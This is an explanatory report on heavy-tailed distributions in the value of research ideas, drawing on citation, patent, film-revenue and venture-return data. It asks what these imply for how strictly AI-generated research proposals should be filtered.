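# Is the value of research ideas heavy-tailed, and how hard should AI-generated ideas be filtered?

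## What a heavy tail is and why it matters for choosing research

An AI system can write thousands of research proposals, but a laboratory can carry out only a few, so someone has to rank them first. The scores that human reviewers and language models give are unreliable. How strict the selection should be depends on how unequal the proposals are in value and how well the scores track that value. If most proposals are worth about the same, ranking them gains little over choosing at random. If one proposal in a thousand is worth more than all the rest together, the value of the laboratory's work depends almost entirely on whether it selects that one.

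Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, so that a few cases can make up much of the total. In an exponential distribution, each step of a fixed size removes the same proportion of the remaining cases. In a heavy-tailed one, that proportion shrinks, so cases far beyond the typical value still occur. Textbook definitions differ, and *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'* (Daniel, 2019) lists more than half a dozen, some of which exclude the lognormal distribution described below. Daniel thinks a broad definition that includes the lognormal is safe for most purposes. That definition suits research ideas because lognormal distributions can be very unequal.

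### Normal, lognormal and power-law distributions

Heights are close to a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its shape is set by the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how far cases typically lie from the mean. About two-thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and about one in 740 lies more than three above it. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the heights of the tallest and shortest men on record as 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. The ratio of the largest to the smallest population among American towns and cities is at least 150,000, which is too large for a bell curve centered on a typical town to produce.

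A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm is normally distributed. Each standard deviation above the median on the log scale then multiplies the value by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. The factor depends on the log-spread σ, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A case one standard deviation above the median is worth 2.7 times as much as the median case at σ = 1, and 7.4 times as much at σ = 2. The few large values also raise the mean above the median, so at σ = 2 about 84% of cases are below average.

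In a power law, the share of cases above a value x falls as a power of x:

P(V > x) ~ x^(-α)

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the number of cases above it by 2^α, however large x already is. With α = 1.5, that factor is about 2.8.

Papers use α for two exponents that differ by one. If the tail index is α, the density, which describes how concentrated cases are around x, falls with exponent α + 1. Mitzenmacher (2001), in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, uses α for the tail index, as does the rest of this report. Newman uses it for the density exponent, as do Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, so an α of 2.5 in either of those papers is a tail index of 1.5.

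### How much of the total the top few hold

For choosing research, the most useful summary of inequality is the share of all value that the best fraction q of cases holds. For a power law with α above 1 it is

q^(1 - 1/α)

In a power law, the cut-off for the top fraction q is q^(-1/α) times the smallest value, and the average above any cut-off is proportional to that cut-off. The top group therefore averages q^(-1/α) times the overall mean, and multiplying this by q gives the formula.

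For a lognormal the share is

Φ(σ - z_q)

Here a fraction q of a normal distribution lies more than z_q standard deviations above the mean (z_q is 2.33 for the top 1%), and Φ(x) is the fraction below the point x standard deviations above the mean. The formula holds because weighting each case by its value shifts the bell curve of logarithms up by σ standard deviations, so a cut-off that was z_q standard deviations above the mean is now only z_q - σ above it.

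| Distribution of value | Share held by top 1% | Share held by top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 100, standard deviation 15 | 1.4% | 13% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 39% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 76% |
| Power law, α = 3 | 5% | 22% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 10% | 32% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 22% | 46% |

A lognormal with σ = 2 is more top-heavy at both cut-offs than a power law with α = 1.5, so the type of distribution matters less than its parameter. The power-law rows also assume that every case follows the power law, but real data usually follow one only above some minimum. When Clauset and colleagues fitted the populations of American towns and cities, the power law covered only the largest 580 of 19,447 places. A top share calculated from that fit is a share of the population of those 580 places.

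How much the laboratory can gain from generating more proposals also depends on the tail. Newman shows that the expected value of the best of n draws from a power law grows as n^(1/α). Going from 100 proposals to 10,000 multiplies that value by about 22 at α = 1.5 and by about 5 at α = 3. In the table's normal example, the same increase improves the best draw by only about 15%. The laboratory gets these gains only if it can recognise the best proposal.

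### Why averages and fitted curves mislead

The variance of a distribution is the average squared distance from the mean, and for a power law with α of 2 or less it is infinite. At α of 1 or less the mean is infinite too. Any real set of measurements has a finite average, but Newman explains that this average is no guide to the next set of measurements, because occasionally a single enormous case outweighs everything before it.

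Newman estimates the exponent for twelve quantities, and five of them, including city populations and website hits, have a tail index between 1 and 2. In that range the mean exists, but the sample average approaches it slowly as the sample grows. Halving the error takes four times as many cases with ordinary data, eight times as many with a tail index of 1.5, and 64 times as many with a tail index of 1.2.

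Lognormals always have a finite mean and variance, but the average of a large sample can still be far from the true mean. At σ = 2, the average of 100 cases has a standard error of about 73% of the true mean, compared with 13% at σ = 1. If the value of ideas had σ = 2, a funder that tried 100 ideas and calculated their average return would know rather little about the average return on the next 100.

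It would help to know which distribution the data follow, but usually nobody does. The traditional test is to plot the data with both axes on logarithmic scales, where a power law makes a straight line. A lognormal makes a curve, but when σ is large the curve is so gentle that it looks straight over several orders of magnitude. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a power law, a lognormal with σ = 2 and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight. At that sample size, their formal test could not reject the power law for any of them. They then examined 24 real data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen were consistent with a power law, but they could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of files downloaded from the web.

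The choice between a lognormal and a power law hardly matters within the range of the data, but it matters a great deal beyond that range, where the best of many thousands of proposals would lie. A lognormal with σ = 2 falls like a power law with α of about 0.9 around its top 10%, about 1.3 around its top 1%, and about 1.7 around its top 0.1%. An analyst who measured the slope at the top 1% and extended the line would expect a one-in-a-million idea to be worth about 1,000 times the top-1% threshold, when the true figure is about 130 times. Estimates of the very best idea's value are therefore suspect, even when the curve behind them fits the data well.

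### Where heavy tails come from

When the data fit two distributions about equally well, a plausible mechanism may be a reason to choose one over the other. Lognormals arise when many independent factors are multiplied together. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution whatever the individual terms look like.

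The physicist William Shockley applied this to research in 1957. He had counted the papers and patents of staff at several large research institutions and found that output per person was roughly lognormal. The blog Dynamic Ecology, in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, sets out his explanation. To publish a paper, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles:

- think of a good problem
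- work on it
- recognise a worthwhile result
- decide when to stop and write up
- write adequately
- profit from criticism
- submit the paper to a journal
- persist with the changes that the journal asks for

If a researcher's rate of publication is the product of their chances of clearing each of eight hurdles, someone 50% better than average at every hurdle publishes 1.5^8, or nearly 26, times as much as an average colleague. Such a large difference in output doesn't require extraordinary talent at any one hurdle. But a chance close to zero at any hurdle brings the whole rate close to zero.

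By the same arithmetic, eight independent steps that each vary by a factor of about 1.4 produce a σ of about 1, and eight that each vary by a factor of 2 produce a σ of about 2. σ is larger if the steps are correlated because people who choose problems well also write well. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues that if several stages improve, the stages that don't become a severe bottleneck. AI can write proposals quickly, which improves the idea stage but leaves the experiments as slow as they were.

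Power laws can arise from rich-get-richer processes, in which larger things grow faster. Mitzenmacher describes a model of the web in which each new page links to one existing page. That page is chosen at random with probability r, and otherwise with probability proportional to the number of links it already has. The number of links per page then follows a power law with tail index α = 1/(1 - r). If half the choices are random, α is 2, and if a tenth are, α is about 1.1. The pages in this model do not differ in quality, so very unequal link counts do not prove that some pages are much better than others. The same is true of citations, which grow in a similar way.

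The two mechanisms are also closely related. Repeatedly multiplying a value by random factors gives a lognormal distribution, but it can give a power law instead if the value cannot fall below some minimum. Mitzenmacher finds the same dispute over which distribution fits better in economics, biology, chemistry and astronomy, and thinks it recurs because of this connection.

### Idea, execution, researcher and attention

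Shockley counted papers per person, which is an indirect measure of the value of an idea. Most data on research have a similar problem because they record final outcomes, which depend on at least four things. The first is the idea itself, meaning what a written proposal contains. The second is execution, or how well someone carried out the plan and measured the result. The third is the skill, reputation and resources that the researcher brings to every project, good or bad. The fourth is the attention that other people later pay to the work, which depends partly on its merit and partly on who noticed it early.

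Some readers of the Dynamic Ecology post challenged Shockley's explanation by pointing out that early success attracts money and credit, which produce more success. Others noted that collaborators can make up for each other's weaknesses at particular hurdles. Either effect could spread out the publication counts without any large difference in ability.

Suppose that measured impact is the product of the four factors, that they are independent, and that impact has a σ of 2. The variances of the factors' logarithms then add up to 4, so if each factor contributes equally, the idea alone has a variance of 1 and a σ of 1. The top 1% of projects by measured impact hold 37% of all impact and average 37 times the mean. But a perfect judge of ideas who picked the best 1% of proposals in advance would get projects averaging only about 9 times the mean, because the rest of the inequality comes from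 things that are not in the proposal. The equal split is only an illustration, and the factors are surely not independent in practice, since strong researchers tend to have better ideas and good work tends to attract notice. Even without these assumptions, a filter on proposals can use only the differences in impact that are predictable from the proposals.

80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) makes a similar distinction for people, between the skew seen in results afterwards and the differences that someone could have predicted. It concludes that such differences can matter a great deal and that people often oversell them. If one model writes all the proposals and one set of agents carries them out, differences between researchers largely disappear, so inequality measured among human scientists may overstate the inequality among AI-generated proposals.

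### Measuring the filter

Predictive validity, written ρ, is the correlation between an evaluator's score and the later outcome the score is meant to predict. It is 0 for a score that carries no information and 1 for one that tracks the outcome perfectly. An ordinary correlation depends on the variance of the outcome, so it has no fixed value when a heavy tail makes that variance infinite. When the outcome follows a very unequal lognormal distribution, a few cases determine the correlation. Correlating scores with the logarithm or rank of the outcome avoids both problems.

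The selection fraction p is the share of proposals that pass, so filtering harder means a smaller p. A false positive is a bad idea that the filter accepts, and a false negative is a good idea that it rejects. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposals are good. A filter with p = 10% passes 100, and if 20 of those are good, it has made 80 false positives and 30 false negatives. Lowering p to 2% passes only 20. If 8 of those are good, the false positives fall to 12 and the false negatives rise to 42. At a fixed p, only a better evaluator reduces both kinds of error.

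Counting errors this way treats all good ideas as equally valuable, but under a heavy tail their values differ greatly. The 42 rejected proposals may include one that was worth more than the other 49 combined. False positives also differ in how much harm they do. Many waste only the resources spent on trying them, but a wrong result that other people rely on can do far more harm than the wasted experiment.

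## How unequally citations are spread across papers

Citations are the most plentiful data on the impact of research, and papers differ enormously in how many they receive. In *How Popular is Your Paper* (1998), Redner counted the citations that 783,339 papers published in 1981 had received by June 1997. The total was 6,716,198, an average of 8.6 per paper, but 47% of the papers had none and 81% had ten or fewer. Only 64 papers had more than 1,000, and the most cited paper had 8,907.

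Redner ranked the papers from most to least cited. Down to about the 12,000th place, where a paper had 85 citations, the count fell roughly as the rank to the power of -0.48. Summing that curve gives the top 1% of papers about 23% of all citations. The slope corresponds to a density exponent of about 3, or a tail index α of about 2. Redner's direct fits to the sparse tail gave lower density exponents, between 2.6 and 2.8, which correspond to α between 1.6 and 1.8. The difference matters because the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less.

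### Inequality within one field

Some of this inequality arises because researchers in some fields cite far more than researchers in others. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, found that a paper with 100 citations was about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. They therefore divided each paper's count by the average for its field and year. In the 14 fields they examined, the rescaled counts lay close to a single lognormal distribution with a log-spread σ of about 1.14 (σ² = 1.3). By the top-share formula in the previous section, the top 1% of papers hold about 12% of their field's citations, and the top 10% hold 44%.

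That 12% is about half the figure from Redner's data, partly because Radicchi and colleagues left out uncited papers. If 47% of papers have no citations, the top 1% of all papers are the top 1.9% of cited papers, and their share of citations rises to about 17%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the mixture of fields in Redner's data.

Not all fields follow the same curve. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the analysis with 184 fields and kept the uncited papers. After rescaling, the share of a field's papers in the overall top 10% ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. It would be about 10% in every field if the curves had the same shape. Citations tended to be spread more unequally in fields with few citations per paper. Much of the difference between fields disappeared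 when Waltman and colleagues left out the uncited papers, which make up about two-thirds of the total in petroleum and aerospace engineering.

Thelwall and Wilson (2014), in *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*, fitted curves separately to 20 subjects, using articles from 2004 and about ten years of citations. Their estimates of σ for cited papers ranged from 0.99 in literature to 1.36 in history, except in rehabilitation medicine, where it was 1.67. These values imply that the top 1% of cited papers receive about 8% to 16% of the citations in nineteen of the subjects, and about 25% in rehabilitation medicine. Citations within a single field are therefore usually much closer to a lognormal with σ = 1 than to one with σ = 2.

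### The dispute over the shape of the tail

Thelwall and Wilson fitted a lognormal, a pure power law and a "hooked" power law to citation counts. The hooked version's density falls as 1/(B + x)^a, where x is the number of citations, so it is flatter than a pure power law among papers with few citations and nearly the same when x is much larger than B. Across all cited papers, the pure power law fitted worst in every subject. The hooked version fitted better than the lognormal by a statistically significant margin in nine subjects and worse in three. When they kept only the most-cited papers, above whatever threshold suited the pure power law best, all three curves fitted about equally well in most subjects.

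The lognormal is also consistent with citations within most individual journals. Stringer, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2010), in *Statistical validation of a global model for the distribution of the ultimate number of citations*, tested 2,184 journals and rejected it for only 30. Large multidisciplinary journals were over-represented among the 30, as expected if the lognormal holds within a discipline and mixing disciplines distorts it.

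*Power laws in citation distributions* (Brzezinski, 2014) examined the most-cited papers among 2.2 million Scopus articles from 1998 to 2002, covering 27 fields and counting five years of citations for each article. Clauset and colleagues' test rejected a pure power law in 13 fields. In the other 14, the density exponent was between 3.24 and 4.69, or a tail index between 2.2 and 3.7, and in most of them the power law covered less than 1% of papers. Even there, a lognormal usually fitted about as well.

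A lognormal would produce tail indices like these. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (Rodríguez Navarro and Brito, 2018) simulated 150,000 papers with lognormal citations and fitted a power law to the top 1%. The fit failed only for the 20 or so most cited papers. A lognormal falls more steeply further out, so it also predicts a higher tail index in fields where the fitted tail covers fewer papers. The table compares the tail indices of six of Brzezinski's fields with those that the same fitting method would find in a lognormal with σ = 1.14.

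| Field | Share of papers in the fitted tail | Tail index found by Brzezinski | Tail index expected from a lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 0.1% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Agricultural and biological sciences | 0.1% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Environmental science | 0.3% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology | 0.4% | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Physics and astronomy | 0.9% | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Chemistry | 2.0% | 2.4 | 2.4 |

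The two columns agree fairly well, given that the neuroscience estimate has a standard error of 0.4. Physics has a slightly heavier tail than the lognormal predicts, and it was the only field where Brzezinski found the pure power law to be the best model.

Brzezinski also cites an earlier analysis of 3.9 million articles, in which the power-law tail made up 2% of a field's papers on average and received about 13.5% of its citations. A lognormal with σ = 1.14 would give the top 2% of papers about 18% of citations, so the shares calculated from that curve may be somewhat high, at least for citations in the first five years.

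Physics has an even more extreme group of papers at the top. Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, counted citations up to 2008 for 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s. A lognormal fitted the papers with fewer than 400 citations, which were 99.7% of the total. A power law with a tail index of 2.15 fitted up to about 1,000 citations. The 190 papers beyond that point, which Golosovsky and Solomon call "runaways", had more citations than either curve predicts, and the excess grew towards the top.

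Okamura's *Scientometric engineering* (2021) studied about 1.6 million preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science. Within each discipline and year, the lognormal fitted almost all cited papers and failed only for roughly the top one in 100,000. Okamura judged the fit from plots and straight-line regressions, a less demanding test than Brzezinski's, but the sample was large enough to include many papers from the extreme tail.

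These results conflict less than they seem to, because the lognormal describes nearly all papers within a field and the dispute is only about a fraction of 1% at the top. That fraction matters when looking for the single best idea among very many. Under a lognormal with σ = 1.14, a one-in-100,000 paper has about 9 times as many citations as a paper that just enters the top 1%. Under a power law with a tail index of 2.15, it has about 25 times as many, and the physics runaways exceed that.

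### Cumulative advantage

These curves don't show that the top papers contain much better ideas, because citations can grow by a rich-get-richer process like the one in the previous section. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed this process for citations in the 1970s and called it cumulative advantage. The more citations a paper has, the more often researchers come across it and cite it.

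Copying references is one way citations become unequal. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) describes earlier work that traced identical misprints from one reference list to another and concluded that authors copy about 80% of citations from other papers' lists. A made-up reference, included as a style example in a publisher's template for conference papers, collected 400 citations. In the simplest copying model, authors pick a few recent papers at random, cite them and copy some of their references. The model produces a highly unequal distribution of citations even though all the papers in it are equally good.

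Cumulative advantage is only part of the explanation. In its basic form, two papers of the same age with the same number of citations have the same prospects. Golosovsky and Solomon found 89 physics papers from 1984 that each had 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986. By 2008 the least cited had 40 citations and the most cited, on a method for modelling metals called the embedded-atom method, had 2,254. Citation rates were steady from year to year, so random fluctuations did not cause the divergence. Something about the papers or their topics must have differed from the start. The difference may have been the quality of the idea, but a widely usable method or a topic that happened to grow would have the same effect.

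Nobody can rerun the history of science to check whether the same papers would become the most cited, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran a similar test with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them the same 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the others at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. A song's popularity in the group without counts served as the measure of its quality.

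Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid, and the inequality increased again. Success also became harder to predict, because a song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers secretly reversed the popularity ranking they showed to 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

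The size of the effect in music is a poor guide to its size in citations, because scientists have better reasons than teenagers to check what they are choosing. The effect probably runs in the same direction, though, since researchers can see citation counts and search engines can sort by them. If so, citations exaggerate the differences in quality between papers. There is also a limit to how well any evaluator can predict citations, since even a perfect judge of the songs could not have predicted which good ones would win in a particular world.

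### How much depends on the researcher

If copying between equally good papers were the only cause, highly cited papers would be scattered at random among authors, and prolific authors would have more of them only because they wrote more. In fact, some scientists have far more than their share. In 2016 Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, proposed a simple model of this. They measured a paper's impact by c₁₀, the number of citations it has ten years after publication, and wrote it as a product:

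c₁₀ = Q × p

Each researcher has a factor Q that stays constant throughout their career. The factor p, which Sinatra and colleagues call luck, varies from paper to paper, and every researcher draws it from the same lognormal distribution. The model is based on their finding that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of that scientist's papers.

They fitted the model to 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. The variance of the natural logarithm was 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q, and the two were uncorrelated, so about 82% of the variance in log impact was between papers by the same researcher. An increase of one standard deviation above the median on the log scale multiplies a paper's citations by 1.6 for Q and by 2.6 for p.

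Differences between researchers therefore contribute little to the inequality between papers. With both variances, σ is 1.07 and the top 1% of papers hold about 10% of citations. If every researcher had the same Q, σ would be 0.96 and the top 1% would still hold about 9%. Moreira, Zeng and Amaral also found that citations to a single researcher's papers are consistent with a lognormal distribution (*The Distribution of the Asymptotic Number of Citations to Sets of Publications*, 2015).

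Q still matters over a whole career. Among physicists with about 100 papers, Sinatra and colleagues expect someone with a Q of 1.2 to have about 30 citations on their most-cited paper, compared with 250 for someone with a Q of 10. Ranking scientists by Q also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or by their most-cited paper.

The word "luck" is misleading when choosing ideas. Sinatra and colleagues obtained p by removing Q from each paper's impact, so p contains everything else that differs between one person's papers, including the idea itself, how well the experiment went, the timing and the attention the paper received. The 0.96 is therefore closer to a ceiling on the spread of one researcher's ideas than to an estimate of it. If half of the variance in log p came from things a reader could see in the written proposal, a perfect judge who picked the best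 1% of one researcher's proposals would get about 5 times the average impact. If all of the variance did, the impact would be about 9 times the average.

The sample probably understates differences between researchers because it contains only physicists who published steadily for decades, and those who left early may have had lower Q. It also counts only citations from the *Physical Review* journals, although Sinatra and colleagues report the same patterns in six other disciplines. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fitted the model to creative careers and found results consistent with those for scientists. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), however, concludes that a constant Q explains differences between people but not how impact changes within a career.

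Simkin's more basic objection is that Q need not be talent. Simkin simulated 1,000 equally able scientists with 25 papers each, where authors were more likely to copy a citation if the cited scientist already had many citations. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers, which would happen only 0.2% of the time if citations did not depend on the author. Simkin also found an error in how Sinatra and colleagues calculated one prediction of the purely random model. Correcting it narrows the gap between that model and the Q model, though the Q model still fits better.

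Sinatra and colleagues accept that Q could reflect a scientist's institution, education or subfield, because the mathematics would be the same. Whatever Q reflects, citations still vary widely among one researcher's papers. So if a single AI model's proposals varied as much as one physicist's papers, having it write all the proposals would reduce the inequality only slightly, but we can't tell from citations to human work whether they vary that much.

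### From citations to the value of ideas

Citations track scientific importance to some extent. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito point out that countries and institutions with more Nobel-winning work also have higher citation indicators. They warn against applying this to single papers, because some discoveries that later won Nobel Prizes were hard to publish and were rarely cited for years.

Simkin's figures for individual scientists are similarly mixed. Of 97 recent Nobel laureates, 90 were on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists, but only 45 were among the top 6,000. Only 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize in mathematics were on the list, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not. But fewer than 1% of mathematicians made the list, so 6 out of 22 is far more than chance would produce.

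Even if citations ranked papers perfectly, they would not show how much more valuable one paper is than another. If value is proportional to citations raised to some power b, the standard deviation of log value is b times that of log citations. With a standard deviation of 1.14 for log citations, the top 1% of papers hold 4% of the value if b is 0.5, 12% if b is 1, and 48% if b is 2.

There are reasons to expect b to be either above or below 1. Cumulative advantage turns small differences in merit into large differences in citations, which points to a lower b. But Golosovsky and Solomon note that researchers eventually stop citing the most prominent papers because the results have become common knowledge. Citations may also miss practical benefits outside science. If these omissions are largest for the best papers, b is higher. We can't determine b from citation data alone, so the 12% is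 a poor guide to how much of the value of research comes from its best ideas.

Citation databases also leave out ideas that never became papers, but a filter for proposals has to screen all ideas, including those that would fail or produce nothing worth publishing. Nearly half the papers in Redner's sample have no citations, so citation counts can't separate the slightly useful ones from the worthless ones.

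A citation count also cannot be negative. A study cited by Simkin found that 92% of later citations to retracted radiation oncology papers treated the work as legitimate. A wrong result that misleads many researchers can therefore be cited as often as a correct one that helps them, so citation counts do not measure the harm of accepting a bad idea.

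## How unequally patents and inventions pay

Money earned measures value more directly than citations do, and it shows how much more one idea was worth than another. Patents are convenient for this comparison because each covers a single invention. But most patents are never sold on their own, so they have no market price and researchers have to estimate their value.

### How researchers value patents

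One way to measure a patent's value is to ask its owner. By the time a patent is old, its owner has seen most of the profit it will bring. But a product may depend on many patents, and the owner has to guess how much of the product's profit came from one of them.

A second method uses renewal fees. Many countries charge regular fees to keep a patent in force, and an owner who pays presumably expects the remaining protection to be worth at least the fee. Researchers can therefore estimate the distribution of patent values from the share of patents that owners drop at each fee. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* recounts that Schankerman (1998) applied this method to nearly all patents applied for in France between 1969 and 1982. A few patents held most of the value in each of pharmaceuticals, chemicals, mechanical engineering and electronics, and a lognormal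 distribution fitted best. The method is weakest for the most valuable patents. Owners renew a patent whether it is worth two or a thousand times the highest fee, so the estimated value of the best patents depends on the distribution that the researcher assumes. Renewals also measure only the value that legal protection adds, and an invention may be worth a lot without it.

A third method uses stock prices. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou, Seru and Stoffman (2017) measured how a company's share price moved in the days after it received a patent. Investors have money at stake, but share prices also move for unrelated reasons. Kogan and colleagues had to assume a shape for the distribution of patent values to separate the patent's effect from this noise. When a company received several patents on the same day, they split the value equally,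 which hides differences between those patents. The method also leaves out patents held by individual inventors and by companies without publicly traded shares.

Finally, researchers can count how often later patents cite a patent. These counts are available for almost every patent, but they reflect technical influence more than profit. The three money-based methods leave out what customers, competitors and later inventors gain.

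### The share that the best inventions earn

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight data sets on the returns to inventions and innovations from private companies and universities. The top 10% of cases earned between 48% and 93% of the total return, depending on the data set. If the returns are lognormal, these shares imply a log-spread σ of about 1.2 to 2.8 and a top 1% share of 14% to 67%. The top 10% of papers in a field receive about 44% of its citations, slightly less than the top 10% share in the least unequal of the eight data sets.

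Scherer and Harhoff conclude that people should not judge a technology programme by its many failures, because a few large successes matter most. They also argue that a funder often has to support many projects to be fairly confident of a notable success, and that even a large portfolio's returns remain substantially variable. If returns are lognormal, the number of projects needed to estimate the average return with a standard error of 10% depends heavily on the data set, ranging from about 360 at the lower σ to about 200,000 at the higher one.

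Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the tail of patented invention value distributions*, asked the owners of German patents applied for in 1977 what their inventions were worth. A lognormal distribution fitted the answers better than a power law or the more flexible three-parameter Singh-Maddala distribution. But the survey covered only patents that West German and US owners had kept in force for the full legal term, so it left out every patent dropped earlier.

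### Estimating the tail index

Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, used extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, to study mainly the most valuable patents. Their main tool was the Hill estimator, which estimates α using only cases above a cut-off. In a power law, the natural logarithm of the ratio of these cases' values to the cut-off averages 1/α, so the estimator calculates that average from the data and inverts it. If the average is 0.5, α is 2.

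A high cut-off leaves few cases, which makes the estimate noisy, while a low one includes cases that do not follow the power law. Silverberg and Verspagen used a procedure that sets the cut-off from the data. For surveys of patent values in the Netherlands and the UK, which recorded values in ranges, they instead found the α that made the observed number of patents in each range most likely.

Silverberg and Verspagen estimated a tail index of 3 to 5 for patent citations and 0.6 to 1 for monetary value. The citation data came from the European and US patent offices and a small set of patents on CT scanners. The monetary data came from the two surveys and Harvard University's licence revenues. At a tail index of 4, a typical case above the cut-off is about 1.3 times the cut-off. At 0.7, the estimate for monetary value in the 2004 working-paper version, it is about 4.2 times the cut-off.

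These estimates do not rule out the lognormal that Harhoff and colleagues preferred, because a lognormal with σ = 3 would also produce a Hill estimate of about 0.7 if the cut-off were at the top 10%. Silverberg and Verspagen agree that the distributions look roughly lognormal overall, but argue that the tails are heavier. Either way, money is distributed far more unequally than citations.

The gap between the tail indices of citations and money gives a rough estimate of how steeply value rises with citations, which citation data alone could not show. If value is proportional to citations raised to a power b, the tail index of value is the tail index of citations divided by b. The two ranges then imply a b between 3 and about 8, so a patent with twice as many citations would be worth at least eight times as much. This is probably too high, because the calculation attributes the whole difference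 to citations. Marketing, market size and luck also make profits more unequal, without making citations a better guide to profit. The citation and money data also come from mostly different patents, and patent citations may behave differently from citations between papers.

### Can returns to research be averaged?

Sornette and Zajdenweber argued in *Economic returns of research* (1999) that returns to research are so unequal that a few decades of data cannot show whether research pays. They had no good data on research returns, so they used film revenues, reasoning that both businesses depend on talent, investment, technology and luck. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* took $868 million in cinemas, the second-highest-grossing film took $349 million, and the hundredth took about $23 million. They estimated a tail index of 1.3 for that year and about 1.5 for 1977 to 1994.

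They then simulated a country that spends 1% of its national product on research each year and receives a return drawn from a power law with a tail index of 1.3. With the productivity they chose, research adds an average of about 1% a year to the economy, but it loses money in about 59% of years and adds 1% or more in only about one year in six. Most of the growth comes from a few very good years. In a longer simulation with less productive research, funding appeared to achieve nothing for long periods.

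Film revenues are weak evidence about research, but most estimates for inventions are at least as extreme. The table shows how many times more cases would be needed to halve the error of an average if each dataset followed a power law. The tail indices for Scherer and Harhoff are inferred from their top-10% shares.

| Data | Tail index | Increase in cases needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
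| Patent citations, Silverberg and Verspagen | 3 to 5 | 4 times |
| Film revenues, Sornette and Zajdenweber | 1.3 to 1.5 | 8 to 20 times |
| Least unequal invention data, Scherer and Harhoff | 1.47 | 9 times |
| Most unequal invention data, Scherer and Harhoff | 1.03 | Billions of times |
| Money from patents, Silverberg and Verspagen | 0.6 to 1 | No increase is enough |

When the tail index α is below 1, the mean is infinite and the largest case remains a substantial share of the total, however many cases there are. Sornette and Zajdenweber put that share at about a fifth when α is 2/3. Their estimate is too low, because as the number of cases grows, the average ratio of the total to the largest case approaches 1/(1 - α), which is 3 when α is 2/3.

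No invention can earn more than the whole world economy, so the true mean must be finite, as it is under a lognormal. But at the higher σ implied by Scherer and Harhoff's data, the average of 100 inventions would be almost no help in predicting the average of the next 100. Sornette and Zajdenweber's conclusion therefore holds for the most unequal data under either curve.

The simulation is less convincing for a whole country because it draws only one return for each year. A country makes many discoveries a year, and good and bad results partly offset each other. At a tail index of 1.3, the total return from 1,000 independent discoveries is about 5 times steadier, relative to its mean, than the return from one. If returns had finite variance, it would be about 32 times steadier. A large country's returns from research funding are thus more predictable than the simulation suggests, though much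 less predictable than standard statistics would imply.

### The argument for backing every credible startup

*Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019) concluded that seed investors, who usually provide a startup's first outside money, would raise their expected return by investing in every credible deal. Othman analysed thousands of deals on AngelList, a platform where investors back startups together and where he was head of data science. He argued that rejecting any deal might be too risky because one success can outweigh everything else.

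The argument holds only if the tail index is below 1 (α < 2 in Othman's notation, which uses the density exponent). The average return then tends to rise with the number of investments, because each new investment might return more than all the earlier ones combined. An investor who rejects some deals will sooner or later reject the best one, and may lose more by doing so than they gained by avoiding bad deals.

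The further the tail index falls below 1, the more an investor loses by backing fewer deals at random. At an index of 0.9, an investor who picks one deal in 100 at random typically gets an average return about 40% lower than one who backs them all. A selective investor therefore has to find deals about 1.7 times as good to do as well as the investor who backs everything. At 0.7, the deals have to be about 7 times as good.

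In Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), Othman explained that "credible" meant past winning seed deals on AngelList, which gives an investor no guidance about new ones. He argued that the conclusion holds even if 90% of the deals lose money. That is true if the mean return is infinite, but the infinite mean came from a theoretical model of startup growth that he had fitted to the data, and it appeared in the model only after a little over five years.

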